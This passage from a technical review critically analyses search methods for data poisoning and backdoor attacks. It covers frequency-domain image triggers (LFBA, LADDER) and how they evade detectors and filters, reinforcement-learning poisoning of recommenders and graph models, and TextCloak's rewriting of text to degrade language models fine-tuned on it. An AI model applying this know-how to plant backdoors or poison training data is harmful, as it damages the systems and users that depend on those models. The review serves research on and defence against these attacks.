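The temperature only determines how many candidates the algorithm draws. Each candidate's positions and amounts are chosen at random, independently of the current trigger, and a candidate replaces the current one only if it scores better. (The printed test keeps candidates with a higher score, although the objective is to be minimised, but the text makes clear that this is a mistake.) The algorithm is therefore random search, since it lacks both ingredients of annealing: small changes to the current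 solution and a temperature-dependent chance of accepting a worse one.

As printed, annealing therefore adds nothing to random search, and the guarantee for random draws applies. Regardless of how the scores are arranged, 441 draws have a 95% chance of finding at least one of the best 0.7% of triggers.

In the abstract of the conference version, Qiao, Liu and colleagues (2025) still call the method simulated annealing and say that it explores the discrete frequency space effectively. Qiao and Liu (2025) released the attack's source code, which is the best place to check the acceptance rule used in the experiments.

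Genuine annealing might do better, for example by moving one wave and keeping the other two. It would need neighbouring triggers to have similar scores and some triggers to be clearly better than others. The second condition is doubtful here, because the preprint's tests suggest that size matters a great deal. On traffic signs, the attack success rate fell below 20% when the limit on each amount was 0.01, while a single wave with a limit of 1 reached nearly 100%. If most slow waves of sufficient size work, a better search would help little.

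### What the trigger achieves

Qiao and colleagues poisoned 5% of the training data on five tasks. Tiny-ImageNet contains small photographs in 200 classes. CelebA contains celebrity faces, sorted here into eight classes by make-up, smile and open mouth. Accuracy and attack success rate are in per cent.

| Data | Clean accuracy, no poison | Clean accuracy, poisoned | Attack success rate | PSNR (dB) |
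|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.41 | 99.39 | 99.72 | |
| GTSRB traffic signs | 98.55 | 98.42 | 99.97 | 43.71 |
| CIFAR-10 | 93.14 | 92.91 | 99.88 | 44.31 |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 54.60 | 53.64 | 99.90 | 43.54 |
| CelebA | 79.20 | 78.79 | 99.91 | 46.27 |

The trigger is very faint. A PSNR of 44.31 means a typical change of about 1.6 brightness levels out of 255, whereas the colour-shift attack allowed changes of about 25 levels. On the four sets of colour images, SSIM was at least 0.994 and LPIPS at most 0.0003.

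Qiao and colleagues attribute the high success rates to their search, since rival attacks choose their triggers without measuring how well they work. The comparison offers little support for this, because FTrojan, an earlier attack with two fixed, hand-chosen frequencies, reached 99.2% to 99.9% on the same tasks. The search can therefore have added at most about 0.7 percentage points. LFBA's advantage in stealth is somewhat larger. On CIFAR-10, FTrojan typically changed pixels by 2.2 levels. But Qiao and colleagues did not test a random trigger with the same three waves and the same size, so how much the search contributed to stealth is also unknown.

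Lowering the poisoning rate to 0.5% on CIFAR-10 still gave an attack success rate above 86%, but success fell to about 20% at 0.1%, which is 50 images. On traffic signs, success was still around 80% at 0.1%.

### Compression and filtering

The most informative experiment compared two runs of the same search, one over low frequencies only and one over the whole spectrum. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10, in per cent, after different treatments of the test images. The last column gives the accuracy of the model with the low-frequency backdoor on clean images treated the same way. The Wiener filter smooths an image by an amount that depends on local contrast, and BM3D removes noise by comparing similar patches.

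| Treatment | BadNets | FTrojan | LFBA, whole spectrum | LFBA, slow waves | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.78 | 99.82 | 99.73 | 99.88 | 92.91 |
| Gaussian blur, 3 × 3 | 15.11 | 6.47 | 7.81 | 98.52 | 72.23 |
| Wiener filter, 3 × 3 | 96.02 | 10.54 | 6.93 | 98.22 | 71.92 |
| BM3D, weak | 98.44 | 15.84 | 13.58 | 99.09 | 88.31 |
| JPEG, quality 90% | 97.85 | 9.36 | 9.54 | 89.75 | 82.72 |
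| JPEG, quality 50% | 92.59 | 8.58 | 8.54 | 75.93 | 76.19 |

The two versions of LFBA do equally well without any treatment, but after treatment the version that searched the whole spectrum fails completely. Its fitness function had no term for robustness, so nothing steered the search away from high-frequency waves. The other version is robust because the attacker chose to search only part of the spectrum, a decision that required no evaluations.

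The trigger is weakest against JPEG compression, even though slow waves were chosen partly because they resist compression. The BadNets patch survived it better, probably because the slow-wave trigger is so faint. JPEG works on blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, and a change of 1.6 levels across a block can shift one coefficient by about 12. At 50% quality, the standard rounding step for a block's overall brightness is 16, so a shift of 12 changes the rounded value in only about three blocks out of four. For the fastest waves, the step is around 100, and rounding nearly always removes the shift.

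Blurring and Wiener filtering also reduce clean accuracy by about 20 points, so few developers would use them. The weak BM3D filter reduces it by under five points and would be a reasonable defence against FTrojan, but it has no effect on the low-frequency triggers.

LFBA also evaded the detectors that had missed the colour shift. Neural Cleanse scored LFBA's models below the alarm threshold on every dataset, STRIP could hardly separate triggered images from clean ones, and pruning never brought the attack success rate below the clean accuracy.

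The evidence that LFBA evades frequency inspection is weaker. Qiao and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 images and found that LFBA's average spectrum looked as smooth as that of clean images, while FTrojan's had two visible spikes. LFBA must add spikes too, because it changes only three positions in the spectrum, but they are hard to see because natural images have large coefficients at those positions. A trained detector, or a defender who subtracted the average spectrum of clean images, might still find them, and the preprint gives no detection rates.

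### Domination and the Pareto front

LFBA combines effectiveness and stealth into one score, which requires choosing how much weight to give each. Multi-objective search postpones that choice by keeping the objectives separate and comparing candidates by domination. One candidate dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. The candidates that no other dominates form the Pareto front.

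Consider four triggers, with lower values better on both measures:

| Trigger | Surrogate's loss | Size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 1.2 |
| B | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.10 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.90 | 0.1 |

B dominates C because it has both a lower loss and a smaller change. In every other pair, neither option dominates, so the front consists of A, B and D. A is the most effective, D is the least visible, and B lies between them.

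If triggers are scored by loss plus $\lambda$ times size, the winner depends on $\lambda$. A wins if $\lambda$ is below about 0.04, D wins if it is above about 2.1, and B wins in between, so C never wins. Some triggers on the front can't win either. For example, a fifth trigger with a loss of 0.5 and a size of 0.4 would be on the front, since no other trigger beats it on both measures, but it would not win for any $\lambda$. Missing it hardly matters here, because it is a poor trade-off compared with B.

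### LADDER

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2024), in *LADDER*, apply this idea to frequency triggers. Several of them also worked on LFBA. They use three objectives:

- Effectiveness, which they judge by retraining a surrogate on the poisoned data.
- Stealth, meaning a small difference between the spectra of clean and poisoned images.
- Robustness to image processing, for which they use low frequency as a stand-in.

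The third objective replaces LFBA's fixed boundary. Instead of forbidding fast waves, LADDER gives the search a reason to move away from them.

The search evolves a population of triggers, much as the genetic attacks on clustering evolve noise masks. It ranks the triggers by non-dominated sorting because it can't use a single score. The triggers on the Pareto front get rank one. The search sets those aside, gives rank two to the front of the remainder, and continues until every trigger has a rank. In the example, A, B and D have rank one and C has rank two, so the search discards C first.

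Selection by domination alone can keep useless triggers. A trigger of size zero has no effect, but it is always on the front because no other trigger is less visible. Adding objectives makes this worse, since a candidate needs to excel at only one of them to survive. If 20 candidates had random and unrelated scores, about 3.6 of them would be on the front with two objectives and about 7.3 with three. In a population of ten, triggers that excel at one objective but are useless overall could soon make up much of the population. Liu, Qiao and colleagues therefore add preference-based selection, which excludes impractical triggers during the search.

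The search ends with a front of several triggers, from which the attacker must choose one. This choice involves the same trade-off that LFBA settled in advance, but the attacker can now see the actual options. An attacker who requires a loss of at most 0.1 and then takes the smallest change would choose B. The attacker still has to set that limit but doesn't have to guess a weight.

### What LADDER cost and achieved

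LADDER's population has ten triggers and runs for 20 iterations, and each evaluation retrains the surrogate for 20 epochs. If every iteration scores ten new triggers, then with the starting population the search takes

$$10 + 10 \times 20 = 210$$

evaluations, or 4,200 epochs. That equals 21 training runs of 200 epochs, the length of the victims' training in the LFBA preprint. The colour-shift swarm made 20 times as many evaluations and used five times as many epochs, for a trigger with only three unknowns. The smaller budget is a real advantage if the resulting triggers are good, but with so few candidates the search can explore very little of the space.

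A search like the one in the LFBA preprint can give a whole Pareto front in one run, because its draws never depend on earlier scores. The attacker could record the loss and the size of each candidate separately, then apply any weight or read off the front without another run. The usual argument for a multi-objective search, that a weighted score needs a new run for every weight, therefore doesn't apply here. A random search with 210 draws would be the natural baseline for LADDER, and evolution is justified only if it finds a better front than that baseline.

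Liu, Qiao and colleagues report an attack success rate of at least 99% on five public datasets. When the images were processed, the rate averaged 90.23%, about 50 percentage points higher than for the attacks they compared it with. LFBA averaged 94.06% over eight kinds of processing on CIFAR-10 images. Because the two tests differ, the averages don't show that LFBA is more robust, nor do they suggest that a separate objective for robustness works better than restricting the search to low frequencies.

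They also report changes to the images that are between 1.12 and 196.74 times smaller than those of other stealthy attacks, by average straight-line distance. The lower figure matters more, since it means the change was about 11% smaller than the closest rival's. In the spectrum, they report an 8.45-fold improvement. Straight-line distance measures the size of a change but not where in the spectrum it lies, so it can't show whether a detector would notice the change. For example, LFBA and FTrojan made changes of similar size, but only FTrojan's stood out.

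### How much the defence tests prove

Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK: The Last Line of Defense*, reviewed 183 papers on backdoor defences and ran more than 3,000 experiments with 16 defences. None of the five attacks they tested uses a frequency trigger, so their results neither confirm nor contradict those of LFBA and LADDER. The results are still relevant to how much weight to give an attack's success against a particular defence.

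Neural Cleanse, which both attacks faced, is a good example. In tests with ten poisoned models per setting, it and similar detectors caught successful BadNets attacks but missed Narcissus, a backdoor that leaves the labels correct. An attack without a patch can evade such a detector even if its search contributes nothing to the evasion. CBD, a defence that changes the training procedure and was among LADDER's tests, gave erratic results on CIFAR-100. Averaged over attacks and networks, the attack success rate under CBD was 46.0% at a poisoning rate of 1% and 13.2% at 5%, while clean accuracy was about 60% and 46% respectively. Surviving such an inconsistent defence is only modest evidence that an attack is strong.

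For one further detector, MM-BD, the text and the appendix table of *LADDER* disagree about the outcome, so that result is best left aside.

Abad and colleagues also found that the best defence changes with the data. Metasift, which tries to pick out a clean subset of the training data, cut attack success to below 1% on the full ImageNet set and kept clean accuracy at about 71%. On CIFAR-100, clean accuracy was around 12%, which made the defence nearly useless. The largest images in the LFBA preprint were 64 × 64 pixels, so its results provide little evidence about victim models trained on full-sized photographs, where at least one defence does well against other triggers.

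When Abad and colleagues repeated one BadNets experiment ten times, the attack success rate after the defence varied widely for more than half of the defences. The LFBA preprint reports single figures without spread. Many of its comparisons between attacks depend on differences of a few tenths of a point, which could easily reverse in another run. Only nine of the 183 papers measured how stealthy their test attacks were. Abad and colleagues recommend choosing attacks that hide in different places, including the frequency domain.

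## Reinforcement learning against recommenders and graph models

A trigger made of a few numbers suits a swarm or a random draw, which proposes all of them at once. Poison for a recommender or a graph model consists of many discrete choices, which reinforcement learning makes one at a time. To poison a recommender, the attacker creates fake users, each with a profile listing items the user has supposedly bought or watched. The aim is usually to make the recommender, once trained on these profiles, show a chosen item to real customers. To poison a model of a social or citation network, the attacker adds fake accounts or papers and links them to genuine ones.

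### A poisoned sample as a sequence of choices

In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes a state, takes an action and receives a reward. When the agent builds a fake profile, the state is the list of items added so far, and each action adds one more. The reward measures how often the recommender shows the target item after learning from the finished profile. The agent follows a policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, usually a neural network with parameters $\theta$, which gives the probability of each action $a$ in each state $s$.

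The attacker wants the $\theta$ with the highest expected reward $R$. One family of methods climbs towards it with the identity

$$\nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}[R] = \mathbb{E}\Big[ (R - b) \sum_t \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid s_t) \Big]$$

where $b$ is a baseline such as the average reward so far. The derivative on the right concerns only the policy, which the attacker wrote. The recommender enters through $R$, a plain number, so it may contain decision trees, hand-written rules or anything else.

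Suppose the policy chooses between films A, B and C with equal probability. It picks B, and the profile earns 0.4, which is 0.3 above the average so far of 0.1. The derivative of the log-probability is 2/3 for B's preference and −1/3 for each of the other two. With a large step size of 5, B's preference rises by $5 \times 0.3 \times 2/3 = 1$ and the others each fall by 0.5. The policy now picks B 69% of the time, and A and C 15% each.

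Q-learning, the main alternative, estimates the total future reward $Q(s,a)$ of each action and then mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. After an action that earns $r$ and leads to state $s'$, it moves $Q(s,a)$ towards

$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, for example 0.9, makes later rewards count for less.

With either method, the policy stores what it has learned from earlier evaluations in its parameters and applies it to profiles it has never tried. If its network represents film D much like film B, a success with B also makes the policy more likely to choose D. Random search doesn't use earlier scores, and a genetic algorithm can reuse only pieces of the candidates it has kept. Reinforcement learning should therefore need fewer evaluations, provided that similar profiles have similar effects.

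### One reward per retraining

As in other poisoning searches, measuring an attack's true reward requires retraining the model, which can be very slow for a recommender. *Practical Data Poisoning Attack against Next-Item Recommendation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2020) puts the time to retrain an online recommender once at a few hours to days. At six hours per retraining, measuring 1,000 rewards would take 250 days.

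The agent also has to learn about many choices from each reward. In KGAttack, the method in *Knowledge-enhanced Black-box Attacks for Recommendations* (Chen, Fan and colleagues, 2022), every action except the last earns zero, and the agent injects several profiles together and credits them all with the same reward. With ten profiles of ten items, the agent would have to learn which of 100 choices were good from one number.

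How much this matters depends on the shape of the reward. For example, a profile might have ten places, each to be filled from one of 20 groups of items, with only one right group for each place. If the attacker can score each place separately, 200 evaluations are enough to find the profile. If the reward stays at zero until all ten places are right, there are about ten trillion profiles to try and the failures give a policy nothing to learn from, so it does no better than chance. Real rewards lie between these extremes. An attacker can ask for a reward after every action, but then every action needs its own evaluation.

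### PoisonRec and feedback from the victim

*PoisonRec* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2020) trains an agent on feedback from the recommender under attack. The agent injects fake behaviour, observes a reward and adjusts its strategy, so each evaluation requires querying that recommender. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthy Recommender Systems* (2022), the reward is the target item's page views. Sellers can easily see page views for their own products, which makes this a more plausible signal than the training losses that some zeroth-order attacks require.

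Song and colleagues handle large catalogues by arranging the possible actions in a binary tree, so the agent reaches an item through a series of two-way choices. Fourteen choices are enough to reach any item in a catalogue of 12,101, the size of one that Zhang and colleagues attacked. The tree still has 12,101 ends, but rewarding the agent for choosing one item also makes it more likely to choose that item's neighbours in the tree, because they share most of the path. Song and colleagues tested the attack on eight recommendation algorithms and four real datasets, and report that it performed well with very limited knowledge of the victim.

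Chen and colleagues later reran PoisonRec alongside their own attack, KGAttack. KGAttack bases its reward on how many spy users, accounts whose recommendations the attacker can read, see the target item. It also narrows each choice with a knowledge graph, a public record of facts such as who directed a film. The agent picks an anchor item from the profile, then adds an item related to it. The table gives the percentage of users whose top 20 recommendations included the target item.

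| Attack | MovieLens | Book-Crossing | Last.FM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 19.1 | 19.3 |
| Random items | 0.0 | 20.2 | 15.2 |
| Target item and random items | 46.4 | 70.6 | 24.2 |
| Target item and related items | 39.8 | 86.2 | 28.2 |
| PoisonRec | 61.0 | 93.0 | 44.2 |
| KGAttack | 67.2 | 93.4 | 45.2 |

Most of the attack's effect on two of the three datasets comes from putting the target item in the profile, which requires no search. KGAttack outperforms the better of the two simple rules by 7 to 21 percentage points.

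These figures are for evasion rather than poisoning, because the victim, PinSage, kept its parameters fixed and only added the fake users to its graph of users and items. Chen and colleagues also poisoned two recommenders that did retrain, NeuMF and KGCN, and KGAttack beat nearly all the other attacks on them. KGCN uses a knowledge graph, and attacks that also used one did markedly better against it.

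An availability attack has no target item to put in fake profiles, so the attacker needs another starting point. In *Multi-agent Attacks for Black-box Social Recommendations*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2023) attack recommenders that also learn from friendships. Before any reinforcement learning, they sorted items into nine groups by popularity and injected ten fake users with profiles from each group. Profiles of the least popular items did the most damage, while profiles of the most popular ones could even improve the recommendations. Fake friendships across separate communities did more harm than random ones. The results of these tiny grid searches guided the agents they then trained, one to choose items and two to choose friends.

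*Fairness Attacks on Recommender Systems* (Wang and Ge, June 2026) proposes giving such an agent a different goal, which is to create fake interactions that make a recommender treat its users or items more unfairly.

### LOKI and the return of the Hessian

Zhang and colleagues judged that an attacker could not get enough feedback from a real recommender, because it limits queries and its owner decides when to retrain it. Their attack, LOKI, instead learns from a simulator, which the attacker builds by training several recommenders on the victim's data and combining their rankings in a weighted vote. This setting counts as black-box because the attacker does not know the victim's model, but the attacker does know every user's full activity history. *Towards Robust Recommendation* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) marks both LOKI and PoisonRec as needing the victim's data.

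Retraining the simulator for every reward would still take too long, so LOKI estimates what retraining would do. Let $f$ be the score that a simulated recommender gives to the target item for some user, $\hat w$ its trained parameters, $H$ the Hessian of its training loss and $N$ the number of training samples. Adding one poisoned sample $z$ with loss $\ell(z, w)$ changes $f$ by approximately

$$-\frac{1}{N}\, (\nabla_w f)^\top H^{-1}\, \nabla_w \ell(z, \hat w)$$

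Statisticians call this an influence function. It contains the inverse Hessian, which is also why hypergradients require a lot of computation. Zhang and colleagues use the standard method of approximating the product of the inverse Hessian and a vector through Hessian-vector products.

If $z$ had continuous features, differentiating the expression with respect to them would give the indirect part of the hypergradient, with the Hessian taken on the clean data. LOKI therefore computes everything a hypergradient attack does except the last derivative, which does not exist for a list of items. The agent receives only rewards, but every reward is computed using derivatives of the attacker's objective through the simulator. By the standard that excludes the Newton shortcut for label flips, LOKI as a whole is not gradient-free. It avoids repeated retraining and any derivative of the victim, but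 it needs Hessian products and a simulator whose loss it can differentiate twice.

The estimate also weakens the case for using an agent. To first order, the effects of poisoned samples add up. One of the two victims, BPRMF, trains on single user-item pairs, so within the estimate an item's contribution does not depend on the rest of the profile. The attacker could score every item once and fill the profile with the highest-scoring ones. Order matters more for the other victim, FPMC, because it also learns which item tends to follow which. But the estimated effect of a sequence is still a sum over successive pairs, so dynamic programming can find the sequence with the largest estimated effect exactly.

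The scores would also take little compute. The vector $H^{-1} \nabla_w f$ is the same for every candidate, so the search would solve only one linear system per simulated model, then compute one gradient and one dot product per candidate. Zhang and colleagues instead describe solving the system for the poisoned sample, which means solving it again for each new sample.

LOKI uses a deep Q-network, a neural network that estimates $Q$. At each step the agent chooses a group of items, and the attack draws an item from that group at random. One group holds the target items, another holds the items that the target users have already chosen, and the rest come from clustering. Using groups shortens the list of actions, but the agent can't control which item is drawn.

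The experiment used the Beauty category of Amazon's product reviews, with 22,363 users, 12,101 items and 146,031 activities. The abstract mentions two datasets and four recommenders, but the experiments in the body cover only one dataset and two recommenders. The attacker promoted 20 items to 20 target users and controlled fake users equal to 3% of the real ones, with 15 activities each. That is about 671 fake users and 10,065 fake activities, which is 7% of the number of real activities.

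Display rate is the share of target users who saw the target items in their top ten. On average, LOKI's display rate was more than eight times that of the best baseline, but the only baselines were random items and popular items. The display rate was also low in absolute terms. Against FPMC it was 0.055, or about one of the 20 target users.

Zhang and colleagues give no number of episodes or rewards, and they do not compare the estimated effects with those of real retraining. This comparison would be useful because the formula describes the effect of one small addition, and 10,000 activities are not a small addition. They argue that the attack would go unnoticed because the distribution of activity per user hardly changes. This is a weak test because 671 users barely alter the overall distribution whatever they do. Each fake user was also more than twice as active as the average real user.

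A recommender can also be poisoned without a reinforcement learning agent. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Deep Learning Based Recommender Systems*, from 2021, treats choosing fake users as an optimisation problem and solves it approximately with several heuristics. The attack still worked when the attacker did not know the architecture and saw only part of the interaction data. It would have been a demanding baseline for KGAttack, but Chen and colleagues left attacks designed for better-informed attackers out of their comparison.

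### NIPA and the hierarchy of choices

A graph model classifies the nodes of a network partly by their links. A graph convolutional network, the standard kind, mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours before classifying the node. In a citation network, for instance, it predicts a paper's subject from its words and the papers it is linked to.

*Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) poisons a graph model by adding fake nodes, because an attacker can open new accounts far more easily than change the links between other people's accounts. The method, NIPA, is an availability attack. In each step, the agent links a fake node to any other node and sets the fake node's label, until it has used up its budget of links.

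With $|V_A|$ fake nodes, $|V'|$ nodes in total and $|L|$ labels, one step allows $|V_A| \times |V'| \times |L|$ combinations. NIPA splits the step into three choices, each with its own Q-network. The first picks a fake node, the second picks the node to link it to, and the third picks the fake node's label. The networks then have to score only $|V_A| + |V'| + |L|$ options. The datasets' published sizes give these counts:

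| Graph and share of fake nodes | Fake nodes | All nodes | Labels | Combined choice | Three choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer, 1% | 21 | 2,131 | 6 | 268,506 | 2,158 |
| Pubmed, 10% | 1,972 | 21,689 | 3 | 128,312,124 | 23,664 |

The hierarchy reduces the number of options the agent has to score by a factor of 124 in the small case and over 5,400 in the large one, which saves computation inside the agent. All 268,506 combinations remain possible, so the hierarchy does not by itself reduce the number of evaluations needed to find a good one. It helps reduce that number only if the networks learn a general pattern, for example that certain genuine nodes are worth linking to from any fake node.

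To compute the reward, the attacker trains a simulated classifier on the poisoned graph and measures its error on validation nodes. The agent receives +1 if the new link raised the error and −1 otherwise. Sun and colleagues chose this rule because the error often changes little from one step to the next, and using it directly made learning unstable. As a side effect, the agent learns to prefer small, steady increases in error to a single large one. With $\gamma = 0.9$, three links that each cause one more mistake give a return of $1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71$, while a link that causes 50 more mistakes, followed by two that cause none, gives $1 - 0.9 - 0.81 = -0.71$.

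As published, this reward requires training a new classifier after every link is added. Sun and colleagues give the fake nodes the same average number of links as the real ones, so the budget is about 75 links on Citeseer with 1% fake nodes and 8,865 on Pubmed with 10%. If training took one second, one episode would take just over a minute on Citeseer and about two and a half hours on Pubmed. A hundred Pubmed episodes would take about ten days. Sun and colleagues do not say how many episodes they ran.

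They compared NIPA with random links and with a gradient attack adapted to fake nodes. These are the victim's accuracies in per cent, averaged over five random splits of the data:

| Data | No poison | Random, 1% | Gradient, 1% | NIPA, 1% | Random, 10% | Gradient, 10% | NIPA, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citeseer | 77.30 | 75.82 | 71.29 | 70.10 | 71.47 | 66.88 | 62.02 |
| Cora-ML | 85.38 | 84.01 | 82.05 | 79.02 | 75.64 | 76.23 | 69.81 |
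| Pubmed | 85.55 | 84.91 | 84.20 | 82.42 | 77.02 | 75.49 | 69.01 |

NIPA did the most damage in every column of the results. Part of its lead comes from choosing the fake nodes' labels, which the other attacks set at random. A version of NIPA with random labels gives a fairer comparison of the links alone. With 10% fake nodes, this version still beat the gradient attack by 4 to 5 points. With 1%, the two were nearly equal on Pubmed, and the gradient attack did slightly more damage on Citeseer, where it reduced accuracy to 71.29%, compared with 71.90% for NIPA with random labels.

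The fake nodes are used only in training, so the loss of accuracy comes from what the model learned. The share of training labels that are fake is much higher than the share of fake nodes added, because the classifier trains on labels for only 10% of the genuine nodes. If the attacker adds 10% more nodes, all labelled, half of the training labels are fake. If the attacker adds 1%, about 9% are fake.

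Sun and colleagues found that broad statistics of the graph, such as how unevenly links are distributed, changed little. But they didn't test any defences, and the fake nodes might be detectable from their features. Each fake node received the graph's average features plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Features in citation networks mostly record which words a paper contains, so noise of that size would be easy to spot.

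### A node-injection attack at test time

*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, July 2026) introduced TIRBA, which also injects nodes with reinforcement learning, but as an evasion attack rather than a poisoning attack. The attacker adds a fake node next to one target node to change the prediction for that node. The reward is the change in the trained victim model's loss, which takes one prediction to measure.

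With one fake node and one link, TIRBA made a graph convolutional network misclassify 63.80% of target nodes on Cora, up from 19.80% without an attack. A random fake node raised the rate only to 23.66%. On Pubmed, the rate was 62.80% with a random fake node and 88.76% with TIRBA.

These results provide little evidence about sequential search, because the attack always links the fake node to the target. With a budget of one link, the agent therefore chooses only the fake node's features. In an ablation test, performance fell most when Lan and Yuan removed a hint that steers those features towards the typical features of another class.

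Their comparison also includes an older reinforcement-learning attack, G²A2C, and a gradient attack, PGD. PGD did better than G²A2C against all four victim models on Cora (for example, 47.97% versus 33.10% on the graph convolutional network), but worse against all four on Pubmed. TIRBA beat PGD on every dataset and against every victim model. Reinforcement learning can therefore outperform a gradient attack at test time, where rewards take little compute, but G²A2C's results on Cora show that it does not always do so.

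### Does learning speed up the search?

To show that an agent speeds up the search, a study would have to compare the best poison it finds with the best found by random or evolutionary search, given the same candidates and the same number of evaluations. Zhang, Chen and Sun and their colleagues did not make this comparison, and neither did Lan and Yuan. Their random baselines draw poison and use it without scoring any alternatives. Chen and colleagues conclude from these baselines that reinforcement learning finds effective strategies through feedback. The results do show that feedback helps, but drawing many random profiles and keeping the best would also use feedback.

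A fair test would let the baseline train as many classifiers as NIPA. On Citeseer with 1% fake nodes, NIPA would train 75,000 classifiers if it ran for 1,000 episodes of 75 links. Random search needs only one classifier per complete set of links and labels, so it could score 75,000 complete candidates with the same number of classifiers. A greedy attacker could instead try 1,000 random actions at each of the 75 steps and keep the best, which at each step gives a 95% chance of finding one of the top 0.3% of actions. Either would be a much stronger baseline than a single random draw, which already did 38% to 63% of NIPA's damage with 10% fake nodes, depending on the dataset.

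The agent's own training adds to the bill. If updating the policy takes an average of $u$ seconds per evaluation, the total becomes

$$C_{total} = N \times (c + u)$$

A tenth of a second to update the agent is negligible when each evaluation requires ten minutes of retraining. But if an evaluation takes only a tenth of a second on a simulator, the update doubles the time per candidate, and random search could score twice as many candidates in the same time. LOKI's influence estimates move it towards this second case, because they make rewards faster to compute and so remove much of the reason to limit the number of evaluations.

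The best evidence for faster learning comes from comparisons between versions of the same agent. On MovieLens, KGAttack put the target item in front of 67.2% of users. When Chen and colleagues let it pick from all items instead of related ones, the figure fell to 62.8%, and without the two-stage choice it fell to 53.2%. On the other two datasets, neither change lowered the figure by more than about three points. Restricting the choices can therefore help an agent, sometimes a lot, but random and evolutionary search could use the same restrictions.

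Training an agent might still be worthwhile over many attacks if a policy trained to promote one item could promote others with few further evaluations. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor Sun and colleagues tested whether their policies could do this.

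## Searching over text for language models and agents

Text is as discrete as a fake profile or a set of links. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker who can see inside the model can still use its gradient to guess at good replacements. Each token $w$ has an embedding $e(w)$, the list of numbers that represents it in the model, and replacing $w$ with $s$ changes the loss $\ell$ by approximately

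$$\big(e(s) - e(w)\big)^\top \nabla_{e(w)}\, \ell$$

The estimate is reliable only for small changes in the embedding, and most token replacements make large ones. Suppose an embedding is a single number $e$, the loss is $(e-1)^2$, and the current token is at 0, where the loss is 1 and the slope is −2. For a token at 1, the formula predicts a change of −2, but the true change is −1. For a token at 3, it predicts −6, but the loss rises by 3. An attacker who wants a low loss and relies on the formula would therefore pick the token at 3, which is the worse choice. For this reason, these attacks usually use the gradient to shortlist tokens and then compute the true loss for each one.

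Many of the most capable models are also closed, meaning their owners sell access to the outputs and keep the parameters secret. A search that needs only scores can work with such a model, but the scores take a long time to compute. If fine-tuning (further training of an existing model on a small dataset) takes an hour, scoring 1,000 candidates takes six weeks, and training a large model from scratch for each one is infeasible. Every search below replaces the full training run with something that takes less computation.

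### One step of fine-tuning

*TextCloak* (Zhao, Ma and colleagues, 2026) uses reinforcement learning to protect published text from people who would fine-tune a model on it without permission. As with the one-pixel shortcut, the data's owner takes the attacker's role and the unauthorised model is the victim. The owner rewrites the questions in a dataset and leaves the answers unchanged.

The policy is itself a language model, Llama-3-8B, which rewrites a batch of questions at a time. The surrogate is another, Qwen3-8B. Each round of the search goes like this:

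1. The policy writes four versions of the same batch.
2. For each version, the owner restores the surrogate to the same starting state and gives it one training step on that version. The step changes only LoRA adapters, small matrices added to the frozen model.
3. The owner measures the surrogate's loss on a handful of clean validation questions, usually eight.
4. The policy becomes more likely to produce the versions that scored above the average of the four.

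The reward for one version is

$$r = \big(L_{rewritten} - L_{clean}\big) + \min(0,\, S_{sem} - 0.9) + \min(0,\, S_{nat} - 0.9)$$

$L_{rewritten}$ is the surrogate's validation loss after a step on the rewritten batch, and $L_{clean}$ is its loss after a step on the original. $S_{sem}$ measures how close the two texts are in meaning. $S_{nat}$ is 1 if the rewritten text is at least as predictable as the original under GPT-2, a small older language model, and below 1 otherwise. Once $S_{sem}$ and $S_{nat}$ both reach 0.9, only the damage counts.

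Before updating the policy, the owner subtracts the mean of the four rewards and divides by their standard deviation. Rewards of 0.30, 0.10, 0.10 and −0.10 become 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Subtracting the mean cancels $L_{clean}$, which is the same for all four versions. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences, so rewards a hundred times closer together would give the same four numbers. A single step hardly changes a model with eight billion parameters, so the differences in loss are probably tiny, and the rescaling magnifies them along with any noise from using eight questions.

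The search took between 1 hour 26 minutes and 19 hours 36 minutes per dataset on one A100 graphics processor. Zhao and colleagues do not give the batch size, but with eight questions per batch, the run on school science questions would have scored about 1,100 versions in 2 hours 35 minutes. Fine-tuning a model on each version would have taken more than six weeks, at an hour per version. The finished policy then rewrote each training set in under ten minutes. But it was trained on the same questions it was protecting, so it is unclear whether the owner could reuse it on new text without a new search.

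These are the accuracies of Qwen3-8B in per cent, averaged over three runs:

| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Clean text | Random tokens added | TextCloak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 78.7 | 91.9 | 91.2 | 37.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 20.7 | 38.5 | 36.6 | 34.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (many subjects) | 36.3 | 49.1 | 47.9 | 39.9 |
| RACE (reading comprehension) | 76.6 | 89.3 | 87.6 | 83.8 |
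| HumanEval (programming) | 74.0 | 80.2 | 74.0 | 72.9 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 63.6 | 67.3 | 62.8 | 41.2 |

The average drop is 17.7 percentage points, but the science and medical questions account for most of it. On the other four datasets, the average drop is 6.5 points. On MATH, the model fine-tuned on protected text got more than three quarters of the benefit of clean text, so the protection largely failed there. The programming test had only 32 problems, so each one changes the score by about three points.

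None of the four older methods that Zhao and colleagues adapted for comparison lowered the average by more than 2.3 points, while appending five random tokens lowered it by 2.7. None of the four was designed for this task; two were made for text classifiers and two for models that learn to match images with text.

### How well one step predicts the damage

The search clearly helps on the science questions. When Zhao and colleagues used the untrained policy as a plain paraphraser, accuracy was 81.8%, compared with 42.7% for the full method in the same test. On MATH the gap was only 1.8 points. They did not try generating many paraphrases with the untrained policy and keeping the best-scoring ones, which would have shown whether the reinforcement learning was necessary.

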